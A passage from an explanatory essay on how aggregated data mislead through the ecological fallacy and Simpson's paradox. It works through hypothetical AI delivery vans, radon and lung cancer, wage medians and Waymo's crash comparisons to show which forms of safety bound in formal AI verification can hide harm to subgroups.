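| Actual rates | 11, 7, 3 | 10, 6, 2 | 7 |

All three rows reproduce the company's records exactly. *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* argues that, contrary to the common view, a more general regression with additional information about each area can distinguish the neighbourhood model from Goodman's. That may be so with many areas and good additional data, but three districts on a perfect line don't provide the information such a test needs.

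Additional information can also let the analyst make a weaker assumption. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it's enough for the subgroup rates to be unrelated to composition among areas that are alike in other measured respects, such as income or region. For the vans, the analyst would compare districts with equally dangerous roads. But the matched areas still have to differ in composition, and sometimes they hardly do. The share of a Southern county's population enslaved in 1860 might account for white support for Wallace in 1968, but it also predicts the county's Black population so closely that including it makes the regression highly unstable. The delivery districts have the same problem, because the AI share rises exactly as the danger falls.

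When Kuriwaki and McCartan tested old and new methods on elections with known answers, every method tended to overstate how differently racial groups voted and to understate how many people split their votes between parties. Some researchers report wide ranges to reflect the uncertainty. *Ignoramus Ignorabimus On Uncertainty in Ecological Inference* (Elff and colleagues, 2008) did this for vote-splitting in New Zealand's 1996 election, and the true figure fell inside its 95% intervals in 95.5% of districts. This suggests that group data can support reliable ranges, though the evidence comes from one election in one country.

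### Where the boundaries run

Redrawing the areas can also change the answer, even if no individual behaves differently. Geographers call this the *modifiable areal unit problem*. *Geographic Variation in Personality is Associated With Fertility Across the United States*, which compares states, notes that the pattern of results often changes when researchers use smaller units, such as counties, or larger ones, such as nations. Robinson's correlations for race and foreign birth became stronger when he replaced states with larger divisions. He explained that merging areas reduces the clustering (*a* and *b* in his formula), and that this usually outweighs the accompanying rise in the correlation inside areas.

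The apparent benefit of AI driving can depend on how the district boundaries are drawn. If the city merged Districts 1 and 3, the new district would have an AI share of 50% and a pooled rate of 6.5, the same as District 2. With both districts at the same point, the analyst could no longer draw a line, and the apparent benefit would vanish. If the city merged Districts 1 and 2 instead, the two remaining points would lie on the original line, and the AI vans would look as safe as before.

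Data from smaller areas can help if the areas differ in their share of AI miles but have equally dangerous roads. Suppose the city split District 2 into two such neighbourhoods, and AI vans drove 20% of the miles in one and 80% in the other. The pooled rates would be 6.2 and 6.8. Extending a line through those points to 0% and 100% gives the correct rates, 6 for human drivers and 7 for AI vans. If the split instead separated safe roads from dangerous ones, it could recreate the original error.

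In 1919, William Ogburn and Inez Goltra had already seen that boundaries could mislead when they tried to work out how newly enfranchised women in Oregon were voting. King recounts their worry that someone could in theory draw the precincts to produce a correlation between women's share of the vote and the result, even if men and women voted identically. Boundaries can also create such correlations unintentionally, because city planners draw districts around rivers, main roads and housing of a similar age, which all affect how dangerous it is to drive there.

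### Radon and lung cancer

A long dispute over radon shows how the fallacy can affect safety regulation. Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in houses. Studies of miners had shown that high doses cause lung cancer, and regulators generally assumed that the risk rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe threshold.

In 1995, the physicist Bernard Cohen tested this assumption with average radon levels and lung cancer death rates in 1,601 US counties. He found lower death rates in counties with more radon. After he adjusted for smoking, the rate fell by roughly 7% to 8% for each additional picocurie per litre, whereas the theory he was testing predicted a rise of about 7%. He put the discrepancy at about 20 standard deviations, far too large to be chance, and concluded that the theory failed at these doses.

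Studies of individuals found the opposite. In 2005, Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies that had home radon measurements and smoking histories for 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 people without it. Risk rose by 8.4% for every additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre (2.7 picocuries per litre), with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 15.8%. Correcting for errors in measuring radon raised the estimate to 16%. In the same year, Daniel Krewski and colleagues pooled seven North American studies, with 3,662 cases and 4,966 controls, and estimated a rise of 11%, with an interval from 0% to 28%. Cohen's county data showed a fall of about 20% for the same increase in radon.

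The leading explanation is smoking, which affects lung cancer so strongly that small differences in smoking rates between counties can hide the effect of radon. Suppose that smokers die of lung cancer at 20 times the rate of non-smokers and that each unit of radon raises anyone's risk by 7%. If the rate for non-smokers not exposed to radon is 1, a county with 1 unit of radon and 30% smokers would have a rate of 7.2, and a county with 3 units and 25% smokers would have a rate of 7.0. The second county has a lower death rate even though radon raises every resident's risk more there.

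Cohen replied that the ecological fallacy didn't apply to his test, because if risk is proportional to dose, a county's deaths depend only on its average dose. He also adjusted for the share of smokers in each county, and found that 54 socioeconomic factors, geography, altitude and climate could explain only a small part of the discrepancy. He calculated that the known links between smoking and radon, such as rural people smoking less and being exposed to more radon, had a trivial effect.

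Cohen's argument about average doses would hold if radon were the only cause of lung cancer. But radon multiplies a risk that depends mainly on smoking, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated within the county. Critics such as the epidemiologist Jay Lubin raised objections of this kind. Cohen's adjustment for smoking also used estimates of how many people smoked, but not how heavily or for how long.

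The most persuasive evidence against him came from his own radon measurements. In 2003, Jerome Puskin compared them with county death rates for other cancers. As radon rose, death rates from cancers strongly linked to smoking fell much as lung cancer rates did. Rates fell less for cancers moderately linked to smoking and didn't fall for those unrelated to it. It's hard to see how radon could protect people specifically against the cancers that smoking causes, so the better explanation is that people in high-radon counties smoked less. The studies of individuals have weaknesses too, and the North American interval only just excludes a fall in risk, but they recorded each participant's smoking, and county averages can't replace that information.

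### A world model fitted to district totals

An engineer who fitted a world model to the three districts' records could make Cohen's mistake without noticing. If the model contained Goodman's line, it would predict that replacing every human driver would cut the average crash rate from 6.5 to 0.3. A verifier could then correctly prove that the rate would stay below 1 in that model. But if each kind of driver kept its present rate in each district, the average would actually rise to 7, and every district would become more dangerous.

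The engineer would not see the problem from the model's fit to past data, which is excellent. Monitoring might reveal it once the company began to change the AI share. If the company raised the share in District 1 from 20% to 30%, the model would predict a fall in the crash rate from 10.2 to 9.0, but the actual rate would rise to 10.3. Because crash counts vary by chance, the vans would have to drive more than 20 million miles in that district before the gap between the predicted and observed rates reached twice its standard error.

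The engineer could instead build a world model that includes every pair of subgroup rates within Duncan and Davis's bounds, since Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to contain a set of possible behaviours. Under the causal assumption that these rates would not change as AI vans took over, the verifier could then guarantee only that the average rate would be at most (51 + 13 + 3.5)/3 = 22.5. This guarantee is true but too weak to be much use, since the actual average would be 7.

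Most of the uncertainty comes from District 1, where AI vans drive the fewest miles. If the company recorded the AI vans' crashes separately in that district alone, their rate of 11 would replace the bound of 51, and the guarantee would improve from 22.5 to about 9.2. Doing the same in District 3 alone would improve it only to 22.3.

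## Which kinds of safety bound can mislead

If a verifier guarantees that the average crash rate across the three districts is at most 9.2, at least one district must be at or below 9.2. A guarantee that the average will be lower than last year's is much weaker, because every district could still become more dangerous. How badly a bound can mislead therefore depends on its form. For each form, an engineer can check whether the bound could hold while every subgroup violates it, and whether it could hold while one subgroup does.

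Most of the examples below return to the fleet whose motorway rate rose from 2 to 3 and whose city rate rose from 10 to 12. Its pooled rate still fell from 6 to 3.9, because the motorways' share of its miles grew from 50% to 90%.

### An absolute cap on a pooled rate

The fleet's original specification is an *absolute cap*, a fixed limit on a rate. The cap is 7 crashes per million miles, and the fleet meets it with a rate of 3.9.

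This form of bound can't fully reverse, because the pooled rate is never below the lowest subgroup rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the same limit for probabilities, so the limit also applies to the probability of a crash. A verifier that proves the cap also proves that at least one type of road has a rate at or below 7, but not which one.

A single subgroup can still exceed the cap, as the city does at 12. A subgroup's rate can't exceed the pooled rate divided by its share of the miles, so a subgroup with a smaller share can go further over the cap. With 90% of the miles on motorways, the cap of 7 limits the motorway rate to about 7.8 but the city rate only to 70. The city limit was 14 when half the miles were there, so the routing system made the cap five times weaker for the city's residents by moving vans out.

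The limit of 70 assumes no crashes on motorways. At the actual motorway rate of 3, the city rate could still reach 43 before the fleet exceeded the cap.

Caps on probabilities can leave small groups with no protection. Suppose a verifier proves that at most one journey in 1,000 will end in a crash. If one journey in 2,000 uses a particular steep lane, every journey down that lane could end in a crash without breaking the cap, provided the other journeys were safe enough.

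### A cap on a total

The company could instead cap the number of crashes at 700 a year. This would also cap the crashes on each type of road at 700, because they are part of the total. Counts also can't show a full Simpson's reversal, since the total must rise if crashes increase on every type of road and fall if they decrease on every type.

Rates can still rise while totals fall. Suppose the company loses half its business and its vans drive 25 million miles on each type of road, at the new rates of 3 and 12. Motorway crashes fall from 100 to 75 and city crashes from 500 to 300, so the total falls from 600 to 375. Yet both types of road have become more dangerous, and the pooled rate of 7.5 would break the cap of 7. If the company instead grew to 100 million miles on each type of road, with rates of 1.5 and 8, it would have 950 crashes and break the cap on the total, even though both types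 of road had become safer.

However, adding safe miles can help a fleet meet a cap on a rate, but not a cap on a total. The fleet drives 10 million city miles at 12 crashes per million. If the vans drove another 10 million unnecessary miles on quiet city streets, at 2 crashes per million, the city rate would fall to 7 and the pooled rate from 3.9 to 3.7. The total would rise by 20 crashes, which would count against a cap on the total.

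### A comparative bound

A *comparative bound* compares a rate with a baseline, such as an earlier period or, in many claims about self-driving cars, human performance. The fleet meets the bound "no higher than before" because its overall rate fell from 6 to 3.9, even though the rate rose on both types of road.

A comparative bound can hold for the pooled rate while failing in every subgroup, because a comparison gives each subgroup its own cap. This can't happen with an absolute cap, which is the same for every subgroup. Motorways are no worse than before only if their new rate is at most 2, and city streets only if theirs is at most 10. The pooled bound replaces these caps with their average at the old mix, which is 6. Let *c*ₖ be subgroup *k*'s old rate, which is its cap, *w*ₖ its old share of the miles, and *w′*ₖ and *r′*ₖ its new share and rate.

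1. The pooled bound requires that R′ ≤ w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ, which is 6 for the fleet.
2. If every subgroup breaks its own cap, then R′ = w′₁r′₁ + … + w′ₙr′ₙ > w′₁c₁ + … + w′ₙcₙ, which is 2.8 for the fleet.
3. Both can be true if the sum in line 2 is smaller than the sum in line 1, which happens when the mix has moved towards subgroups with low caps.

If every subgroup has the same cap *c*, both sums equal *c* and the two lines contradict each other. A full reversal is therefore impossible in the special case of an absolute cap.

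If the fleet's new pooled rate is above 2.8 and no higher than 6, the rates on both types of road may have risen. At the new mix, both rates could have more than doubled, to about 4.3 on motorways and 21.4 in the city, before the pooled rate returned to 6.

An engineer writing a formal specification would probably enter the baseline as a number and ask the verifier to prove that the rate is "at most 6". That is the same predicate as an absolute cap of 6. A proof of it rules out both types of road being above 6, but it doesn't rule out both being worse than they were. Summarising the proof as "no worse than before" is therefore a mistake, and one that is easy to miss.

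Comparative bounds can also raise false alarms. If the fleet's two years had happened in the opposite order, the motorway rate would have fallen from 3 to 2 and the city rate from 12 to 10, but the pooled rate would have risen from 3.9 to 6 because more of the miles were in the city. A verifier would correctly report that the fleet had violated the bound, even though it had become safer on both types of road. This could easily happen to a delivery company that won many new customers in the city.

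### A trend condition

A specification might require the crash rate to fall every year. This is a series of comparative bounds, and it may seem safer than a single comparison because a one-off change in the mix can't satisfy it for long. But a gradual change can. Suppose the routing system moves a tenth of the miles to motorways each year while driving gets steadily worse:

| | Motorway share | Motorway rate | City rate | Pooled rate |
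|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Year 1 | 60% | 2.25 | 10.5 | 5.55 |
| Year 2 | 70% | 2.5 | 11 | 5.05 |
| Year 3 | 80% | 2.75 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Year 4 | 90% | 3 | 12 | 3.9 |

Each year the pooled rate falls while the rates on both types of road rise. This can't continue indefinitely, because the pooled rate can't fall below the lowest subgroup rate, which is itself rising. If the pooled rate fell below 2, the lowest subgroup rate at the start, at least one type of road would have to be safer than it was then. Above 2, a long run of falling pooled rates is only weak evidence that either type of road has become safer.

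Slow changes in a population's makeup can also hide progress. Brookings' *When average isn't good enough* describes how American school scores fell overall between 1992 and 2012, even though each ethnic group improved. White students went from 75% of the total to 57%, and Hispanic students, whose average scores were lower, from 7% to 22%. Those twenty years would have violated a condition that overall scores must not fall.

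### A condition on a median

Medians are popular in specifications because a few extreme cases barely move them, but this is a drawback when the extreme cases are the harm to be limited. If 49 of 100 vans crashed every month and the other 51 never did, the median number of crashes per van would be zero. A cap on the median therefore places no limit on a subgroup that makes up less than half of the population, while a cap on the mean limits every subgroup to some extent.

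Like a mean, an overall median lies between the lowest and highest subgroup medians, so an absolute cap on it can't fully reverse. A comparison of medians can reverse, however, even if the mix stays the same. Suppose three vans work on motorways and three in the city, and the company counts each van's minor collisions over two five-year periods:

| | Motorway vans | City vans | Median of all six |
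|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 0, 1, 5 (median 1) | 5, 8, 9 (median 8) | 5 |
| Second period | 1, 2, 4 (median 2) | 2, 12, 12 (median 12) | 3 |

Both groups' medians and total collisions went up, but the overall median fell from 5 to 3 because it depends on the vans in the middle of the combined list, and those vans improved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2013) similarly warns in a technical note that subgroup medians may not move consistently with the overall median, either because the subgroups' weights have changed or because the shape of the distribution has.

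The best-known example comes from those wage figures. Floyd Norris of the New York Times observed that between 2000 and 2013, the median weekly wage in the US rose by 0.9% after inflation but fell at all four levels of education he compared (Hern, *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox*, 2013). The Bend Bulletin's *Wage disparity still growing* (2013) gives the median as $827 a week in early 2013, only $8 more than thirteen years earlier in 2013 prices.

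Official figures for full-time workers aged 25 and over support the pattern. The table compares the first quarters of 2001 and 2013, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2001). The last column gives Norris's figures, which start a year earlier and are adjusted for inflation.

| | Share of workers, 2001 | Share of workers, 2013 | Median, 2001 | Median, 2013 | Rise before inflation | Norris's change after inflation, 2000–2013 |
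|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 8.8% | 7.0% | $371 | $457 | 23.2% | −7.9% |
| High school only | 31.3% | 26.3% | $513 | $651 | 26.9% | −4.7% |
| Some college | 28.4% | 27.4% | $613 | $741 | 20.9% | −7.6% |
| Degree | 31.4% | 39.3% | $922 | $1,189 | 29.0% | −1.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | $624 | $827 | 32.5% | +0.9% |

The overall median rose faster than the median of any of the four groups, whichever measure of inflation is used. Consumer prices rose by about 32% between the two quarters, so the overall median rose slightly in real terms while the four group medians fell. If prices had risen by 33%, all five would have fallen, so this reversal is genuine but slight, and less firm than the first finding.

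Norris's main explanation was that the workforce contained many more graduates, who were the best-paid group even though their pay had fallen. The share of people with jobs had also dropped less among graduates than among people with only a high school diploma or some college.

The reversal also depends on how one groups the workers. The Bureau's tables split graduates into people with only a bachelor's degree, whose median rose by 27.8% before inflation, and people with an advanced degree, whose median rose by 33.5%. The second figure is higher than both inflation and the overall rise, so the reversal is no longer complete with five groups instead of four.

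In *Simpson's paradox and real wages*, Downey repeated the comparison with figures up to 2019. By then the overall median had risen by about 5%, while real wages were lower than in 2000 for people with a high school diploma, some college or a bachelor's degree. Wages were about the same for people with advanced degrees and slightly higher for those who had not finished high school. Downey suspects this last increase may come from low-paid workers losing their jobs or moving to part-time work, since the Bureau's figures include only full-time workers. A safety condition on a median has the same weakness if people or vehicles drop out of the count after being harmed.

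### A bound on mean exposure

Exposure to a hazard is sometimes easier to measure than harm, so a specification limits the average exposure instead. This is enough to limit average harm if harm is proportional to exposure, as Bernard Cohen assumed when he defended his county averages for radon. It is not enough if harm grows faster than exposure.

Suppose the exposure is the number of shifts a driver works in a day, and the expected harm from fatigue is the square of that number. If two drivers each work one shift, their mean exposure is 1 and their total harm is 1 + 1 = 2. If one stays at home and the other works a double shift, the mean is still 1, but the total harm is 0 + 4 = 4. A cap of one shift per driver on average therefore allows the harm to double.

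For squared harm, the gap has an exact formula. If *d* is a person's exposure, then:

mean of d² = (mean of d)² + variance of d

If harm is the square of exposure, mean harm equals the square of the mean exposure plus the variance, and a cap on the mean limits only the first term. In a group of *n* people with mean exposure 1, mean harm is 1 if everyone is equally exposed, but *n* in the worst case, where one person gets all the exposure. If harm grew more slowly than exposure, calculating harm from the mean exposure would overstate the harm of an unequal distribution.

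A bound on mean exposure can mislead even when it is applied to each subgroup separately. Suppose a company has two motorway drivers and two city drivers, who each work one shift, and the harm from each driver is the square of the number of shifts they work. The company then gives one driver in each pair 1.8 shifts and the other none. Mean exposure falls from 1 to 0.9 shifts in both subgroups, but total harm in each rises from 2 to 3.24.

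A limit on each driver would solve this. If nobody works more than *D* shifts, then *d*² ≤ *Dd* for every driver, so the mean harm is at most *D* times the mean exposure. With a mean exposure of 1 and a limit of 2, the mean harm can't exceed 2, the value the single double shift produces.

### A condition on a proxy

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is hard to define formally, but that engineers can often find a proxy that is easier to define and measure. They warn that a proxy may match people's judgements of harm in normal situations but stop matching them once a system optimises for it. This is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

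A proxy that an engineer chooses from group averages can fail even without such optimisation. In the three districts with self-driving vans, crash rates were lower where AI did more of the driving, so the company might require AI vans to drive at least 90% of the miles in every district. Extending the line through the district averages to 90% gives a predicted crash rate of about 1.6. But within each district, the AI vans crash slightly more often than human drivers. If both kept their present rates in each district, raising the AI share to 90% would increase the district crash rates from 10.2, 6.5 and 2.8 to 10.9, 6.9 and 2.9.

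The proxy improves while the harm gets worse in all three districts, so this form of bound can fully reverse. Goodhart's law concerns a correlation that breaks down when a system exploits it, but here the correlation between AI driving and safety held only across districts, never among vehicles on the same roads. An engineer could have found this by comparing the two kinds of van within one district before any verifier relied on the proxy.

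### The same cap in every subgroup

The company could also require at most 7 crashes per million miles on motorways and at most 7 in the city. Any fleet that meets both caps also meets the pooled cap, because a weighted average of numbers that are at most 7 is at most 7. The converse is false, since this fleet meets the pooled cap with a rate of 3.9 even though its city rate is 12.

The implication depends on the cap being the same everywhere. A fleet can do no worse than before on each type of road and still do worse overall, as the example with the two years reversed showed, so a company that wants both guarantees has to state both.

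Each subgroup's cap also applies to an average over the people, places and journeys in that subgroup. A city rate of 7 could consist of 9 million miles at a rate of 5 and 1 million miles at a rate of 25 on the old town's narrow streets. Smaller subgroups reduce this problem, but a company then has to measure each rate from fewer miles and prove that it meets more caps. Methods for handling caps on many subgroups at once are meant to make this manageable.

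### Bounds in the guaranteed safe AI literature

Dalrymple and colleagues name several forms that a guarantee might take. The strongest is a proof that the system meets its specification for every input. If the specification concerns single events, such as "no van hits a pedestrian", the proof involves no averaging, so Simpson's paradox cannot arise. If the specification is about the fleet's crash rate, the proof is just as rigorous, but it covers only the average.

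A more modest guarantee is an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. This is an absolute cap on a rate pooled over all the ways events could unfold in the model. It can't fully reverse, but it can hide a rare situation, like the steep lane, in which a violation is nearly certain.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term *societal risk curve* for yearly limits that regulators could set on harmful events of different sizes. Each point on the curve caps a total. The curve usefully distinguishes a few disasters from many small accidents, but it doesn't show who is harmed. If the AI vans drove twice as many miles under the same curve, each mile would have to become safer, and if they drove fewer, each mile could become more dangerous.

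The specification languages they mention can express either kind of cap. One consists of linear inequalities between *reachability probabilities*, the probabilities that a system ever reaches certain states. An inequality can require the probability of a crash to be at most 0.0001, which is a pooled cap. Another inequality can require the probability of a crash in the city to be at most 0.0001 times the probability of entering the city, which is a cap for journeys that go there.

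*Probabilistic computation tree logic* is a formal language for statements such as "from this state, the probability of a crash within an hour is at most 0.0001". If an engineer requires this only at the start of the day, the bound applies to an average over everything that might happen later. If the engineer requires it in every state the system can reach, it limits the risk in every situation the model distinguishes. A model of total miles and total crashes doesn't distinguish motorways from city streets, so neither requirement would help the people in the old town.

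A safety bound can also apply either to the average over candidate world models or to each model separately, just as it can with subgroups. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a verifier to use a probability distribution over models or a set of them. Suppose a distribution gives 99% weight to a model in which the probability of harm is 0.0001 and 1% weight to one in which it is 0.05. The average is about 0.0006, which meets a cap of 0.001, but if the second model is right, the true risk is 50 times the cap. Requiring the bound to hold in every model of a set prevents this, as a cap in every subgroup does, but a single very pessimistic model could then block a system that is probably safe.

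The table compares the eight forms. "Full reversal" means that the condition can hold while every subgroup goes against it.

| Form of bound | Example | Is a full reversal possible? | Can it hide one subgroup? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap on a pooled rate | At most 7 crashes per million miles | No | Yes, up to the cap divided by the subgroup's share | The pooled rate lies between the lowest and highest subgroup rates |
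| Cap on a total | At most 700 crashes a year | Not in counts, but possible in rates | Yes | A total doesn't depend on the number of miles |
| Comparative bound | No higher than before | Yes | Yes | Each subgroup has its own baseline, and the mix can change |
| Trend condition | Lower every year | Yes, but not indefinitely | Yes | It is a series of comparative bounds |
| Condition on a median | The median van has no more collisions than before | Yes for a comparison, even with a fixed mix; no for an absolute cap | Yes, without limit if the subgroup is less than half of the population | The median depends only on the middle of the distribution |
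| Bound on mean exposure | One shift per driver on average | Yes, if harm grows faster than exposure | Yes | Harm also depends on how unequal the exposures are |
| Condition on a proxy | AI vans drive at least 90% of miles | Yes | Yes | A correlation between groups may not hold within them |
| Same cap in every subgroup | At most 7 on each type of road | No | Not one of the listed subgroups, but possibly a smaller one inside them | Each subgroup's rate is also an average |

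## Safer than a human driver: a comparative bound in use

The best-documented comparative bound on an AI system is the requirement that automated vehicles cause less harm overall than human drivers. Engineers call this a *positive risk balance*. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published enough data for outsiders to check whether its cars meet the requirement. The problems in the delivery fleet example also arise in disputes over Waymo's data.

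### From an ethics commission to regulation

The German government set up an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Rule 2 of its 2017 report allows licensing only if automated systems promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Rule 3 accepts the risks that technology can't remove, as long as the balance is positive. According to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), the German car industry then adopted this positive balance as its guide to acceptable safety. Their *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that Waymo and its former competitor Cruise both made a positive balance the main criterion in their public claims about safety.

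Regulators have relied on this bound much less. The US does not approve vehicles before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles pass tests of particular features, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) orders recalls for specific defects. Koopman and Widen note that NHTSA's decisions have not historically considered a vehicle's net risk. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping in slow motorway traffic, relies on tests and on comparison with a competent and careful driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that make the roads safer overall, which is a positive risk balance with no numerical threshold.

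The EU's 2022 rules for the type approval of fully automated vehicles suggest a pooled limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on accident data for existing vehicles. The limit is indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can justify them. It is also an absolute cap, so a vehicle could meet it without being safer than human drivers on the same roads.

### Choosing the human baseline

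Human crash rates vary so much with circumstances that the choice of baseline can decide the result. Koopman and Widen report that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. An automated vehicle that drove only on the Turnpike, no better than people do there, would look much safer than the state's average driver. Koopman and Widen also imagine a company comparing a new vehicle that drives on empty streets in fair weather with an average driver whose car is twelve years old and who sometimes drives in snow or at twilight.

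Tesla's figures for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, have this problem. Tesla has reported fewer crashes per mile with Autopilot on than with it off. But people use it mainly on motorways, where everyone crashes less, and its users may differ in age from other drivers. The transport researcher Noah Goodall adjusted for road type and driver age in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data* (2023). Koopman and Widen report that, after adjustment, the estimated crash rate for early adopters was 11% higher with the system on. This reversed the comparison, although the estimate is uncertain because Goodall had little data.

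The same cars were still much safer than the average US vehicle, which lacked comparable safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*. If better equipment cut a car's crash rate by 30% and the automated driver then raised it by 11%, the car would still crash 22% less often than average. It would have a positive risk balance, but its owner would be safer with the automated driver switched off.

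### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's figures, released on 24 September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Both comparisons include crashes regardless of fault.

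Waymo's human benchmark comes from police records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It also assumes that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police, which raises the human rate from about 2.6 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% lower than even the uncorrected human rate.

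Waymo then standardises the human rates to its own mix of places, so it can't improve the comparison just by moving its cars to safer districts. Standardising also gives both pooled rates the same weights, which makes a full reversal across those places impossible.

The table compares Waymo's injury crashes per million miles with its benchmark. The last column gives an independent estimate for a different measure, crashes between 2021 and 2024 that people would normally report to the police.

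| | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crash rate | Human benchmark | Difference | Independent estimate, reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not covered |
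| All cities | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

Waymo's rate varies little between cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The overall reduction therefore depends heavily on where the cars drive. If Waymo operated only in Phoenix and Los Angeles, the reduction would be about 68%, even though its cars would drive the same way.

The improvement also extends to the most vulnerable road users. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected for human drivers; 9 that injured cyclists, against 65; and 8 that injured motorcyclists, against 43. Among crashes between vehicles, the reduction was largest at intersections (15 injury crashes against 404) and smallest in front-to-rear collisions (88 against 169), so the overall result does not reverse in any of these groups.

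### What outside researchers found

The independent estimates come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, leaving aside the cost of damaged sensors. They counted 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that the human rate was 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower than the human rate, close to the company's own estimate of the reduction.

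The two comparisons disagree most in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there gives extra weight to the areas where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with drivers across the whole urbanised area. Dense districts usually have more crashes, so the IIHS estimate may understate the benefit on the streets that Waymo uses. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that the city's figure may also reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable.

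The 4% rise in Austin is very weak evidence of a problem. Collision Repair Mag reports that Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the human rate for all four cities, human drivers would have about two reportable crashes over that distance, so one fewer Waymo crash would have turned the rise into a large fall.

Even the overall IIHS figure compares two rates that weight the cities differently. The human rate of 4.06 is 900,509 crashes divided by 222 billion miles, which weights each city by how much people drive there, while Waymo's 1.28 weights each city by how much Waymo drives there. Part of the 68% gap could therefore be a composition effect, but not all of it, because the reductions within the three main cities are also large.

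Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, raises a different objection. An empty car has no occupants to injure, and 52% of the driverless vehicle crashes in Jang's data involved empty cars. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang cautions that trips with passengers may also differ from empty ones in route, time and speed.

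Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of the benefit, but argues that they can't account for most of it, because its figures include people outside the car and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% less frequent than the benchmark. This is a good defense of the total benefit, but it doesn't establish how much safer passengers are than the people around them.

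Other differences in conditions are harder to check. Jang describes a 2024 study by Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human drivers. Automated vehicles did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high when turning. The study included cars with driver assistance as well as driverless ones, so its results may not apply to Waymo. But Waymo's comparison couldn't reveal a similar weakness at dusk, because the human mileage data are annual averages with no breakdown by time of day.

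Deaths are still too rare for a separate comparison. At the US average that Koopman and Widen use, one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have about four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered. None of these results applies to other companies, since only Waymo publishes the necessary mileage. The claim that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers is therefore about a population in which the rate is known for only one subgroup, Waymo's vehicles.

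### Shifting risk onto pedestrians

Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. They imagine vehicles that halve road deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives overall, but people who may never ride in one bear the extra risk.

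They propose instead that a system should meet several conditions together. The comparison with human drivers must be like for like, and the system must not shift risk onto disadvantaged or vulnerable groups. It must also avoid negligent driving, follow industry safety standards and leave no unreasonable risk in any particular behaviour. In 2020, a European Commission expert group similarly recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls.

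Waymo's data show how little a pooled bound would protect pedestrians without such a condition. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so they could have had 841 more, all injuring pedestrians, and still matched the benchmark overall. There would then have been 848 pedestrian injury crashes instead of 7, about nine times the 93 expected for human drivers.

This is an extreme case, and Waymo's actual record for pedestrians is excellent. But smaller shifts in risk are plausible, because engineers choose how a car balances its passengers' comfort and safety against the safety of people outside. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the example of wealthy passengers who face no risk of death while poorer pedestrians face three times their current risk.

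Incident counts alone can't show that risk has shifted. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department, most of which involved robotaxis getting in the way, happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. They acknowledge that it is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency services. Without the number of emergencies and robotaxi miles there, we can't tell whether residents face an unusual risk or fire engines and robotaxis just meet there more often.

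A per-mile comparison can also miss harm from extra driving. Koopman and Widen warn that robotaxis may draw passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer than cars. But at Waymo's injury rate, total crashes would increase only if nobody would otherwise have driven more than about four-fifths of its miles. That seems unlikely for a taxi service at present, but could become more likely if rides became much cheaper.

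### The cost of waiting

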